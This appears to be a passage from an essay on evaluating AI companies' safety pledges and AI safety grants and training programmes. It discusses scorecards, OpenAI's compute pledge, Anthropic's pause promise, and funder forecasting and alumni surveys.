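### What a zero can mean

A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing. Suppose 10 of the 16 companies have a programme to detect insider threats, but only two have described theirs in public. Fourteen companies would score zero, including eight that had kept their promise.

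Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They argue that companies that make high-profile promises should expect outsiders to judge them on public evidence. They also argue that using only companies' own disclosures is fairer because each company controls its score. They accept that too much detail about security could help thieves, but they think other companies could disclose more without much danger, since at least one company met each of the indicators for model weights.

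This is a good argument for asking companies to publish more, but a score of zero still isn't evidence that a company broke its promise. The exception is the commitment to report publicly, which a company fails to meet by publishing nothing. Companies averaged 64% on that commitment, which is probably the scorecard's best evidence that they fell short.

Companies' control over the evidence can also make them look better than they are. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. However, Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce no credit for its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, because the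 company didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

Assessors have to make such choices when promises are vague. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that even a bug bounty that excludes many problems with models "arguably complies with the commitment". He also said OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models altogether. Yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for this commitment. OpenAI may have changed its scheme in the months between the two assessments, or the assessors may have applied different standards.

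OpenAI also got full marks for red-teaming. Transformer relays a Washington Post report that the company rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024, in one week. Wang and colleagues excluded news reports and leaks, so this could not affect the score. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, soon after the announcement, that the promise doesn't explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore test thoroughly, find serious dangers, release the model anyway and still score 100%.

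Some companies scored well on promises that didn't apply to them. Fourteen of the 16 got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they don't make models that produce either. Such a company gets four of the 30 points without marking anything, as many as Apple got in total. An evaluator could avoid this by rating the indicator "not applicable" and leaving it out of the company's average.

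### Whether the promises changed anything

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a company acted because of its promise. For example, all 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, but companies have to tell customers what their products can do, and Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly rewards this reporting.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Those eight had 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues doubt that their later start explains the difference. They suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, part of the 69% reflects what those companies would have done anyway.

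Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, also scored higher, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the rest. Four of the companies launched the forum five days after the White House announcement, and Ee and O'Brien took the launch as a sign that the commitments had some weight. But an industry body takes longer than five days to set up, so the companies must already have been preparing it. They may have done so because of the negotiations with the White House or for reasons of their own, and it's impossible to tell which from the timing alone.

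A better test would score the same companies on what they had published by June 2023. It would also score, at both dates, similar companies that never signed. If the signatories improved more, the promises would be a plausible cause. Wood and Howes used ongoing aid projects in the same way to measure the effect of outside reviewers. The comparison would still be imperfect, because companies that planned to improve may have been more willing to sign.

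Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments. A commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. It should be tailored to what each company does, since a commitment to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models. Companies should also report publicly on what they did, for example six months after signing, and explain what they changed because of the commitment. These reports would still be self-evaluations, but outsiders could check them.

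### The Seoul promise and the frameworks it produced

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. This promise was easier to check because it had an output and a deadline. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), 20 companies have now signed, four more than at the summit, and eight of them had not published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the 12 (60%) that had published one, but names only six that had not. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which signed in Seoul but appear on neither list.

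By June 2026, two of the eight, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, reports that companies without a framework got some credit for signing safety commitments. If those included the Seoul commitments, the index gave the two companies credit for a promise they had broken.

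A company can publish a framework and still commit to very little. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria covered how each company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable, reduces them, and assigns responsibility. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored highest, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from nuclear power, aviation and other industries with decades of experience. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better without inventing new practices.

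Companies look better when a review only checks whether their frameworks contain an element. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that nine frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company should take extra precautions. Stelling and colleagues applied a harder test, whether a company defines how much risk it will accept, and every company scored below 25%. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

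They also gave lower scores for "we may consider" than for "we will". A scorecard that measures only whether companies kept their promises favors the vaguer wording, because a company that says it "may" pause can't break its word. This matters more under California's SB-53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine makes a firm promise more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid making one.

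Scoring the text of a framework has the reverse weakness, because a company can write an excellent framework and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Evaluators therefore need separate scores for how much a company promised and how much of that it did.

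The scoring also raises a question of independence, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. G42 may have deserved its rank, since a framework written with the help of risk specialists should do well on a test of risk management, but it would have been better for an outsider to score that company.

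### Why scorecards disagree about the same company

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and preparation for extreme risks. Staff collected public evidence and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

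This lets experts consider evidence that a yes-or-no indicator would miss, but outsiders can't recalculate the result as they can with Wang and colleagues' scores. Some indicators also have little to do with whether a company kept its commitments, such as whether it answered the institute's survey or endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

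| Scorecard | What it scores | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google or Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, evidence to end of 2024 | Published evidence of keeping the White House promises | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% |
| AI Lab Watch (2025), July | Safety practices, with most weight on assessing risks | 17% | 27% | 21% | 5% |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | The text of the safety framework | 33% | 34% | 20% | 21% |
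| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 37 indicators, graded by experts (A+ is 4.3) | 2.28 | 2.66 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable. Meta's 67% is the share of indicators it met under loosely worded promises. Its 5% comes from AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's project, which rates companies against his view of what they should do.

The order of the companies is more informative. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch put Meta 16 points behind. Stelling and colleagues say they read only the frameworks. Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios and makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

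AI Lab Watch scores companies on much more than the framework. Risk assessment has 27% of the weight, and Google DeepMind scored 29% on it while Meta scored 1%. Supporting safety research has 14% of the weight, and Google DeepMind scored 56% while Meta scored 28%. Those two categories account for about 70% of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta.

The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks support this explanation. In that part of the index, which uses SaferAI's indicators but different graders, Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a C−. The scorecards therefore mostly rate the two companies' frameworks as similar in quality, but they give different weight to a framework relative to everything else a company does.

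Grades can also change for trivial reasons. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* to 2.28 in July 2026, and its grade in the results table fell from C+ to C. That drop of 0.03 is far too small to show that OpenAI had become less safe, and the panel had also gained a member between the two editions.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

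In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It made an unusually specific promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that its total computing budget never came close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for specialised chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

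According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never made clear whether the promised 20% meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The 1% to 2% that the team received was far too little on either reading.

The original wording also allows a more lenient reading, because it referred to the computing power secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the pledge would total 20 units, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI's computing power later grew to 400 units, five units would be only 1.25% of it, which is within the reported range. The company could also claim it has until July 2027 to provide the rest. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, notes that the pledge doesn't define how to measure computing power or how anyone would verify it.

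Even so, the reports of repeated refusals make it hard to believe that OpenAI was trying to keep any version of the promise. The sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but there were several, and OpenAI could have answered them by publishing the figures. It did not immediately respond to Quartz. Later in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company.

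The new version is a different promise because "safety work" could include filters on a chatbot as well as research on superhuman systems. OpenAI could therefore meet it while devoting almost nothing to the original problem. This resembles outcome switching in medical trials. An evaluator should record two separate findings: the Superalignment team apparently didn't get what OpenAI had promised, and nobody outside the company can check the broader claim.

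### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

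Anthropic's main justification was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If it stopped alone, it would fall behind while less careful companies carried on, and the world might be no safer.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unconvinced, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening similar pledges, and argued that companies will drag each other's standards down if each can relax its own whenever a competitor does. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported on the index, described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

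Anthropic's argument may well be right about the effects of stopping alone. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to pause is only useful if it still holds when pausing would hurt the company. On the other hand, the old promise was weaker than its critics sometimes imply. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause in version 2.2, from 2025, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. In that case, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act.

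The promise to pause was also conditional, so Anthropic could keep it for years without pausing. To show that Anthropic broke it, an evaluator would need evidence that the company didn't pause when its safeguards fell short of the old standard. Without that evidence, the evaluator can say only that Anthropic withdrew the promise. Anthropic could still pause after withdrawing it.

A scorecard can easily miss such a change. In the index, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B− in July 2026, even though the company had removed the promise by then. The reviewers praised the framework's detail and its provisions for outside review, and those improvements may be real. But someone who looked only at the grades would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

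Anthropic also made a related promise that it can't remove by changing its framework. In Seoul, it and the other signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The text makes no exception for what competitors do. However, the companies set the thresholds themselves, so they can comply by raising them.

### Old wording, new wording or both

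If evaluators scored companies only on the current wording of their promises, companies could avoid failing by changing that wording. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. A draft isn't a firm promise, but the public should still know about the change.

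In other cases, scoring a company only against the old wording would be unfair. The company may discover that a test doesn't measure what it was supposed to, or that a safeguard blocks useful work without reducing risk. If replacing either one lowers its score, the company has a reason to keep a bad policy.

Scoring each version of a commitment and averaging the scores, as the World Bank does when a project's objectives change, works badly for a promise that applies only in an emergency. Suppose a company promises to pause if a model crosses a threshold, keeps the promise for 30 months because no model comes close, and withdraws it two months before a model crosses the threshold. If the scores were weighted by time, the old promise would count for 30 of the 32 months, and the company would look almost perfectly reliable despite withdrawing the promise shortly before it would have applied.

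It seems better to publish the two verdicts separately, and to keep checking the company's conduct against the old wording after the change. For the three cases here, the record might look like this:

| Promise | Against the old wording | Against the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power | Apparently missed on most readings | Outsiders can't check |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Withdrawn, which alone doesn't show a breach | No promise to pause alone, so none to break |
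| xAI: capability thresholds | Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks in the draft | No such thresholds to exceed |

The record should also include the date the company announced the change and its stated reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification. For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, and the company replaced it with one about "substantially accelerating from historical rates". They contrasted this with Anthropic's extensive public explanation, which at least lets outsiders judge its reasons.

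A company's explanation for weakening a commitment is more convincing if it comes before the commitment becomes inconvenient. A company that makes a threshold less precise a year before any model approaches it may simply have learned something. If it does so after seeing a model's test results, evaluators should treat the old threshold as the main test and ask the company to publish those results.

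## Reviews of AI safety grants and training programmes

Outsiders can score AI companies' promises because companies make them in public. The aims of AI safety grants are often less clear, and funders have published little about whether their grants achieved those aims. Most existing reviews come from the funders themselves.

The main exception is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which rated grants from two of the fund's early rounds. The fund backed small, speculative projects and came to focus mostly on AI risk. Open Philanthropy published an account of its $1,186,000 contribution to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research competition. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, discussed some of the projects that experts chose to fund through Manifund, a platform that gives them budgets to spend. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers the blog Astral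 Codex Ten's grant programme, which funds many causes besides AI safety.

| Funder | Grants reviewed | Who judged them | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | 23 of the 28 in two rounds, about 3% of all the grants it ever made | An outside researcher | Brief online searches |
| Open Philanthropy | One grant, to a competition that funded 37 projects | Its own staff | First-year reports and the staff's own involvement |
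| Manifund | A few, chosen by hand | A new member of staff | Published work and a grantee's comments |
| ACX Grants | All 73 from two rounds | The blog's author | Grantees' own updates |

### Grants that leave no trace

Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, about two years or more after the grant. He rated 6 of the 23 grants more successful than expected, 5 as successful as expected, 3 less successful than hoped, and 3 unsuccessful. He found very little information about the other 6. He left out 5 more grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

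Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, but his table is more favourable. Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations (48%, or 65% of the 17 he could judge), and they received about 40% of the money. The six grants he could not judge matter a lot because they received more than a third of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of public results as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some grants, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find.

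The ACX review has a similar gap, because 17 of the 73 grantees sent no update. They may have done worse than the rest, since the World Bank found that projects with late reports tend to get lower ratings. But Sempere's experience suggests that it would be wrong to count them all as failures.

Even a well-documented success can be hard to interpret. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. They drew about 963,000 views in total, or 4 cents per view if the grant paid for all nine videos. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he said its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from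 supporters, so he would probably have made some of the videos without the grant.

Sempere kept most of his verdicts private because he feared that a wrong one could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk. That concern is reasonable for individuals but applies less to large companies. Outsiders can't check the private ones, though they can check the scores for the White House commitments.

The Long-Term Future Fund itself later commissioned some evaluations but was unhappy with the results. It had also stopped requiring applicants to accept public reporting of their grants. A former manager argues in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that this attracted better applications. It may have, but it also means that people outside the fund can't evaluate grants they don't know about.

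In 2026, EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced that the Long-Term Future Fund would close. The fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. EA Funds called it "highly impactful" and noted that many organisations had received their first money from it, but this does not show that they needed that money. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised regular public reports that assess impact.

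### What the money changed

Open Philanthropy's account of the 2015 competition is the most careful of the four about what would have happened without the grant. Most of the 37 projects would have received money without Open Philanthropy's contribution, so their results are weak evidence of what its grant achieved. Its staff therefore looked at the roughly eight projects that had been below the funding cut-off when they decided to contribute. The first-year reports suggested that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

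On that view, Open Philanthropy paid roughly $148,000 for each of eight extra projects. Its staff accepted that the Institute might have funded some of the eight anyway by giving other projects less. They also thought many of the 37 projects might have gone ahead in some form without the competition, especially those by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time.

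Open Philanthropy also influenced which projects won. Its adviser Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of those received grants. Open Philanthropy believes these four would not have advanced without him and largely credits itself with their funding. But if they hadn't won, other proposals would probably have received the money. The benefit of Amodei's advice is therefore how much better these four were than the proposals they displaced, and nobody estimated that difference.

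This account is not independent. One writer had helped the Institute run the competition, another had been Open Philanthropy's main contact for it, and the Institute's staff reviewed the text before publication. Still, it is fairly candid. The main contact thought the grant had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. The staff also became more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as AI safety to win a grant, a problem that a count of funded projects would not show.

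Manifund's largest claimed success is helping a research team start sooner. In late 2023, four of its experts gave a total of $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Richardson thinks the team would probably have found other funding, but that the early money brought Timaeus into existence several months sooner. The team's leader, Jesse Hoogland, also says the money let them start months earlier. If so, Manifund can take credit for those extra months of work, but not for everything Timaeus has published since.

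The review, which Richardson calls "low-confidence hot takes", includes an invitation to fund the programme. Richardson chose which projects to discuss, so we can't work out a success rate from them. Another project, an overview of AI safety research, had received $9,000 from two experts. Richardson does acknowledge that one of them thought less of the grant than Richardson did.

### When grants change direction

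One ACX grant funded software to check the design of drug trials. The team made its method far faster and showed it to regulators, then switched to AI safety research after OpenAI released GPT-4. The blog's author wrote that his programme "(almost) always approves" of such switches. The switch may well have been a good decision, but a review should still record that the team didn't finish the original project. Otherwise a grant could count as a success because of any good work its recipients did later, whatever the grant was for.

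He bases his overall assessment of the programme on a rough calculation. Startups that began with ACX grants were worth about $50 million, and an early investor would typically have owned 5% of them, a stake worth $2.5 million. Startups made up about a fifth of the grants. If the other four-fifths did equally well, they would be "worth" $10 million, compared with about $3 million spent on the whole programme.

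The blog's author treats this only as a sanity check. It is a weak one, because it assumes that the charitable projects did as well as the startups, which is what a review should test, and because much of the startups' value came from a single company. He was more impressed by the lobbying groups he had funded, but he wondered whether lobbyists are simply better than scientists at sounding successful.

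### One failed grant and the price of checking

In 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for a video game meant to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off. Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, pointed out that the fund had published reports on what it funded but not on the results. The fund's main evaluator for the grant replied in the comments that it was a bad grant in retrospect because the developer didn't seem to have done very much with it.

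The evaluator also argued, correctly, that one failure is weak evidence against the fund because most early-stage projects fail. Nicolae's choice of an odd-looking failure has the same weakness as Hirschman's preference for successes. But this defence works only if enough other grants succeed, and the fund never published the figures that would show whether they did. It had some of this information from the progress reports grantees sent every six months.

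A commenter on *Review of Past Grants* suggested spending 2% of the grant budget on outside evaluation. For a fund that gives away $1 million a year, that would be $60,000 over three years, enough to pay someone for several months' work. With 98% of the budget left for grants, the evaluation would pay for itself if it made future grants just over 2% more valuable. That seems achievable for a fund that makes hundreds of similar grants, but it would be harder for a small funder, which has fewer grants to learn from and improve.

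### Writing down the odds

A *scored forecast* gives an evaluator a firmer basis for judging results. Before paying for the sandbagging test, a funder might write, "We are 70% confident that three developers will run it within a year of the grant's end." A year after the grant ends, someone marks the forecast true or false.

The funder can learn little from a single forecast, because something with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. With many forecasts, it can check whether events it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. If they did, its forecasts are *well calibrated*.

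Forecasting each grant's chance of success is especially useful to a funder that expects most of its grants to fail. Suppose 3 of its 20 grants succeed. If it gave each one a 15% chance, it should have expected 3 successes. If it gave each one a 40% chance and the grants are independent, the probability of 3 or fewer successes was less than 2%, so it was probably overconfident. Sempere suggested that the Long-Term Future Fund's success rate might show that it was taking the right amount of risk, but nobody can test that without knowing what chance of success the fund gave its grants.

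Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports on predictions that staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made about grants of all kinds. Of the 2,850 predictions, 1,345 had come due. Staff had marked 743 of these true or false, and the average Brier score was 0.217.

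That score is only slightly better than the roughly 0.25 a forecaster would get by knowing only that about half of the predicted events happened. The staff's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones lowered the score by 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and calibration errors added back about 0.004. The staff therefore had a good idea of how often things would go well but a limited ability to predict which things would. Prieto says that they made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, so more careful forecasts might have scored better.

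Prieto also reports that staff were overconfident when they felt most certain. Events they gave a more than 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. However, there were just eight such forecasts, so the degree of overconfidence is very uncertain.

There is also reason for caution because forecasters usually scored their own forecasts and could give themselves the benefit of the doubt, and because some forecasts had little to do with whether a grant did any good. For example, one was an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew the grant, which depends partly on the funder's own opinion.

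GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly for health programmes in poor countries, found a similar pattern. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events that staff considered likely happened slightly less often than they predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened slightly more often. Staff were also too optimistic about how quickly things would happen.

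One of GiveWell's unresolved forecasts concerned a grant for chlorine dispensers, which let households treat their drinking water. In January 2022, staff gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. In April 2023, they didn't have enough new data to update the estimate. The grant later turned out to be one of GiveWell's clearest disappointments. Open Philanthropy had 487 overdue forecasts, which could hide bad news in the same way.

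### Looking back at GiveWell's grants

In 2025, GiveWell also began publishing "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from selected grants with what happened. The table uses results from GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* and, for Fortify Health, its *May 2026 Updates*.

| Programme | Result |
|---|---|
| New Incentives: cash for vaccinating children in Nigeria | About twice as cost-effective as expected |
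| Fortify Health: fortified flour | Far more cost-effective than expected |
| Against Malaria Foundation: bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | About as cost-effective as expected |
| Dispensers for Safe Water: chlorine dispensers | About a third as many users as expected |
| Results for Development: advice to Tanzania's government on treating pneumonia | More clinics stocked the medicine, but the cause is hard to establish |

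These cases are not a random sample, so we can't estimate a success rate from them. But they show that an estimate can be much too high or much too low, even when the funder has studied the programme in detail. GiveWell concluded that its first $17 million for New Incentives had saved around 8,000 lives, about twice as many as it would have expected for the money.

GiveWell discovered the problem with the chlorine dispensers almost by chance. Evidence Action, the charity that ran them, monitored their use itself. A separate study in Kenya found far less chlorine in people's water than the charity's figures implied, so GiveWell and Evidence Action commissioned independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell then decided not to renew the grant of about $65 million. An AI safety funder could be misled in the same way if it asks only the researchers behind the sandbagging test how many developers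 use it, so it should also ask the developers.

The Tanzanian programme resembles many grants for AI policy work. While GiveWell paid for advice to the government, the share of health facilities that stocked a pneumonia medicine rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government was already working towards that goal, so GiveWell's staff looked at medicines the programme had not targeted and found that their stocks grew more slowly. That is some evidence that the advice helped, though the government might have favoured the pneumonia medicine anyway.

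The evaluator of the video game grant warned donors not to expect analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's from anyone who funds work on the long-term future. This is fair for measuring progress towards the final goal. GiveWell can estimate deaths prevented from the number of children vaccinated because there is good evidence about what vaccines do, and nobody has similar evidence for AI safety papers. But GiveWell learned most of what it discovered about the dispensers by checking whether people used them, and a funder could also check whether people use a safety test.

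### What alumni surveys can't show

Training programmes should be easier to assess than research, because an evaluator can find out where their alumni work. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 programmes had published. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published its full cost per outcome.

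Some well-funded programmes published very little. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, said that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define the term or say how many graduates it had counted. AI Safety Camp, with a budget of at most $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people already interested in the field, so some who became much more active afterwards might have done so without it.

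The audit could cover only public information. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated his programme's impact in detail but never shared the results. After the audit, another programme, ML4Good, published its own study, which included a response rate, a full cost per outcome, and measures chosen before the survey, but no comparison group. ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort.

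MATS has published more than most programmes. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes answered a survey, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% worked on AI alignment, either in an organisation or independently, which is about 56 of roughly 157 alumni. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't determine from the survey where in that range the true share falls.

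A later MATS survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. Its results table shows that about 95% of the 106 people analysed worked at AI safety organisations. But for the most recent cohort, the table lists 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI. Most of the cohort must be in both categories, so the figures don't show how many work on safety. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound.

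It is harder to establish what alumni would have done without the programme. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines two very different answers. Alumni also can't know how their careers would have gone otherwise, and gratitude to a programme that treated them well may influence their answers.

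From the same survey, MATS also reported that 30% of alumni would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suggests that such motivated people might have entered the field anyway, so some of the programme's apparent effect may come from choosing good applicants. That is plausible, but they may also have been willing to come unpaid because they expected the programme to help them a great deal.

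### Near misses and lotteries

Suppose a programme costs £2 million and trains 100 people, and 80 of them work in AI safety 18 months later. The programme also follows up 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place and finds that 55 of them work in AI safety too. About 25 of the 80 are then attributable to the programme, which puts the cost at £80,000 per added researcher. Dividing by all 80 would give £25,000.

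Even with 100 people in each group, the difference of 25 has a margin of error of about 12.5 from chance alone. The programme might have added between 13 and 37 researchers, at a cost of roughly £53,000 to £160,000 each. Though imprecise, this estimate of how many researchers the programme added is more useful here than an exact count of its alumni.

The comparison could be biased in either direction. The people who got in may have been slightly stronger, which would make the programme look better than it was. Some of the people who narrowly missed out may have joined similar programmes, which would make the difference understate the value of training. It would still be the right figure for a funder deciding whether this particular programme is needed.

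A programme can also place someone in an AI safety job without adding a researcher to the field. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the programme only changed who got the job. If this were true of 10 of the 25, the programme would have added 15 researchers, at about £133,000 each. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this, and suggests asking hiring managers what they would have done without the candidate they hired.

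Thomas-Walters proposes a more refined comparison, *regression discontinuity*, in which the evaluator looks at how outcomes vary with application scores. Better applicants will probably do better anyway, but that should make success rise gradually with scores. A sudden jump at the admission cut-off would be evidence that the programme itself made a difference.

This works best if applicants on either side of the cut-off are almost equally good. They probably are, because selection is imprecise. Thomas-Walters cites a set of ratings of how promising 60 junior researchers were, in which the differences between a senior researcher's first and later ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. An applicant half a point below the cut-off might easily be better than an applicant half a point above it.

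The study wouldn't need a survey, since career histories and publications are often public. Programmes already have the scores, though they would need a legal basis to use them for research. Small cohorts are a bigger obstacle. A simple comparison needs about 50 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 55%, and about 290 to detect one between 80% and 70%. Regression discontinuity needs more people than that. LASR Labs trains 12 to 16 people at a time, so programmes of that size would have to combine their data.

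MATS could do more on its own. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers. Each mentor or research stream ranked its applicants, made offers to the top ones and put others on a waiting list. An evaluator could compare people who got an offer with those next on the same list.

An admission lottery would provide stronger evidence. If a programme has 100 places and 150 applicants it considers good enough, it could choose 100 of them at random. The admitted and rejected applicants would then be alike on average, even in things nobody measured, such as motivation, whereas the near-miss method can only make that plausible.

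Kidd objects that a lottery might drive away some MATS mentors, who are volunteers and want to choose the best people. He says good mentors are harder to find than good fellows. He also argues that advanced AI may arrive within a few years, so every cohort matters, and that the programme's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

His point about mentors is a serious objection to a lottery, though a mentor who can't choose between two applicants might accept a coin toss. The argument about time is weaker, because MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22 and a study of its early applicants could have finished years ago. As Thomas-Walters replied, a near-miss study of past cohorts wouldn't change whom any mentor works with.

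Someone from ML4Good also objected that a near-miss study would compare only the weakest people admitted with the strongest rejected, whereas the programme expects its three best participants to have more impact than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both arguments are speculative. A funder could use a near-miss study to decide whether to pay for more places, but it would be weaker evidence about whether the programme should exist.

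ACX Grants could use the same method for research grants. It funded 42 of 654 applications in its 2025 round (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025). Following up the strongest of the 612 rejected applications would show how many of those projects went ahead without its money.

### Whether safety funding helped build AI companies

A programme can also do harm. Some MATS alumni said it took time they could have spent learning to program, or made them feel they didn't belong in the field. In the 2024 survey, only 1 of 72 respondents worked on making AI more capable. The broader worry is that people and money meant for AI safety have helped companies build powerful AI sooner.

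*What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) lists several examples of such funding, including Jaan Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind, investments in Anthropic by Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. Most of the discussion that followed was about the OpenAI grant, which gave Open Philanthropy a seat on the company's board for a few years.

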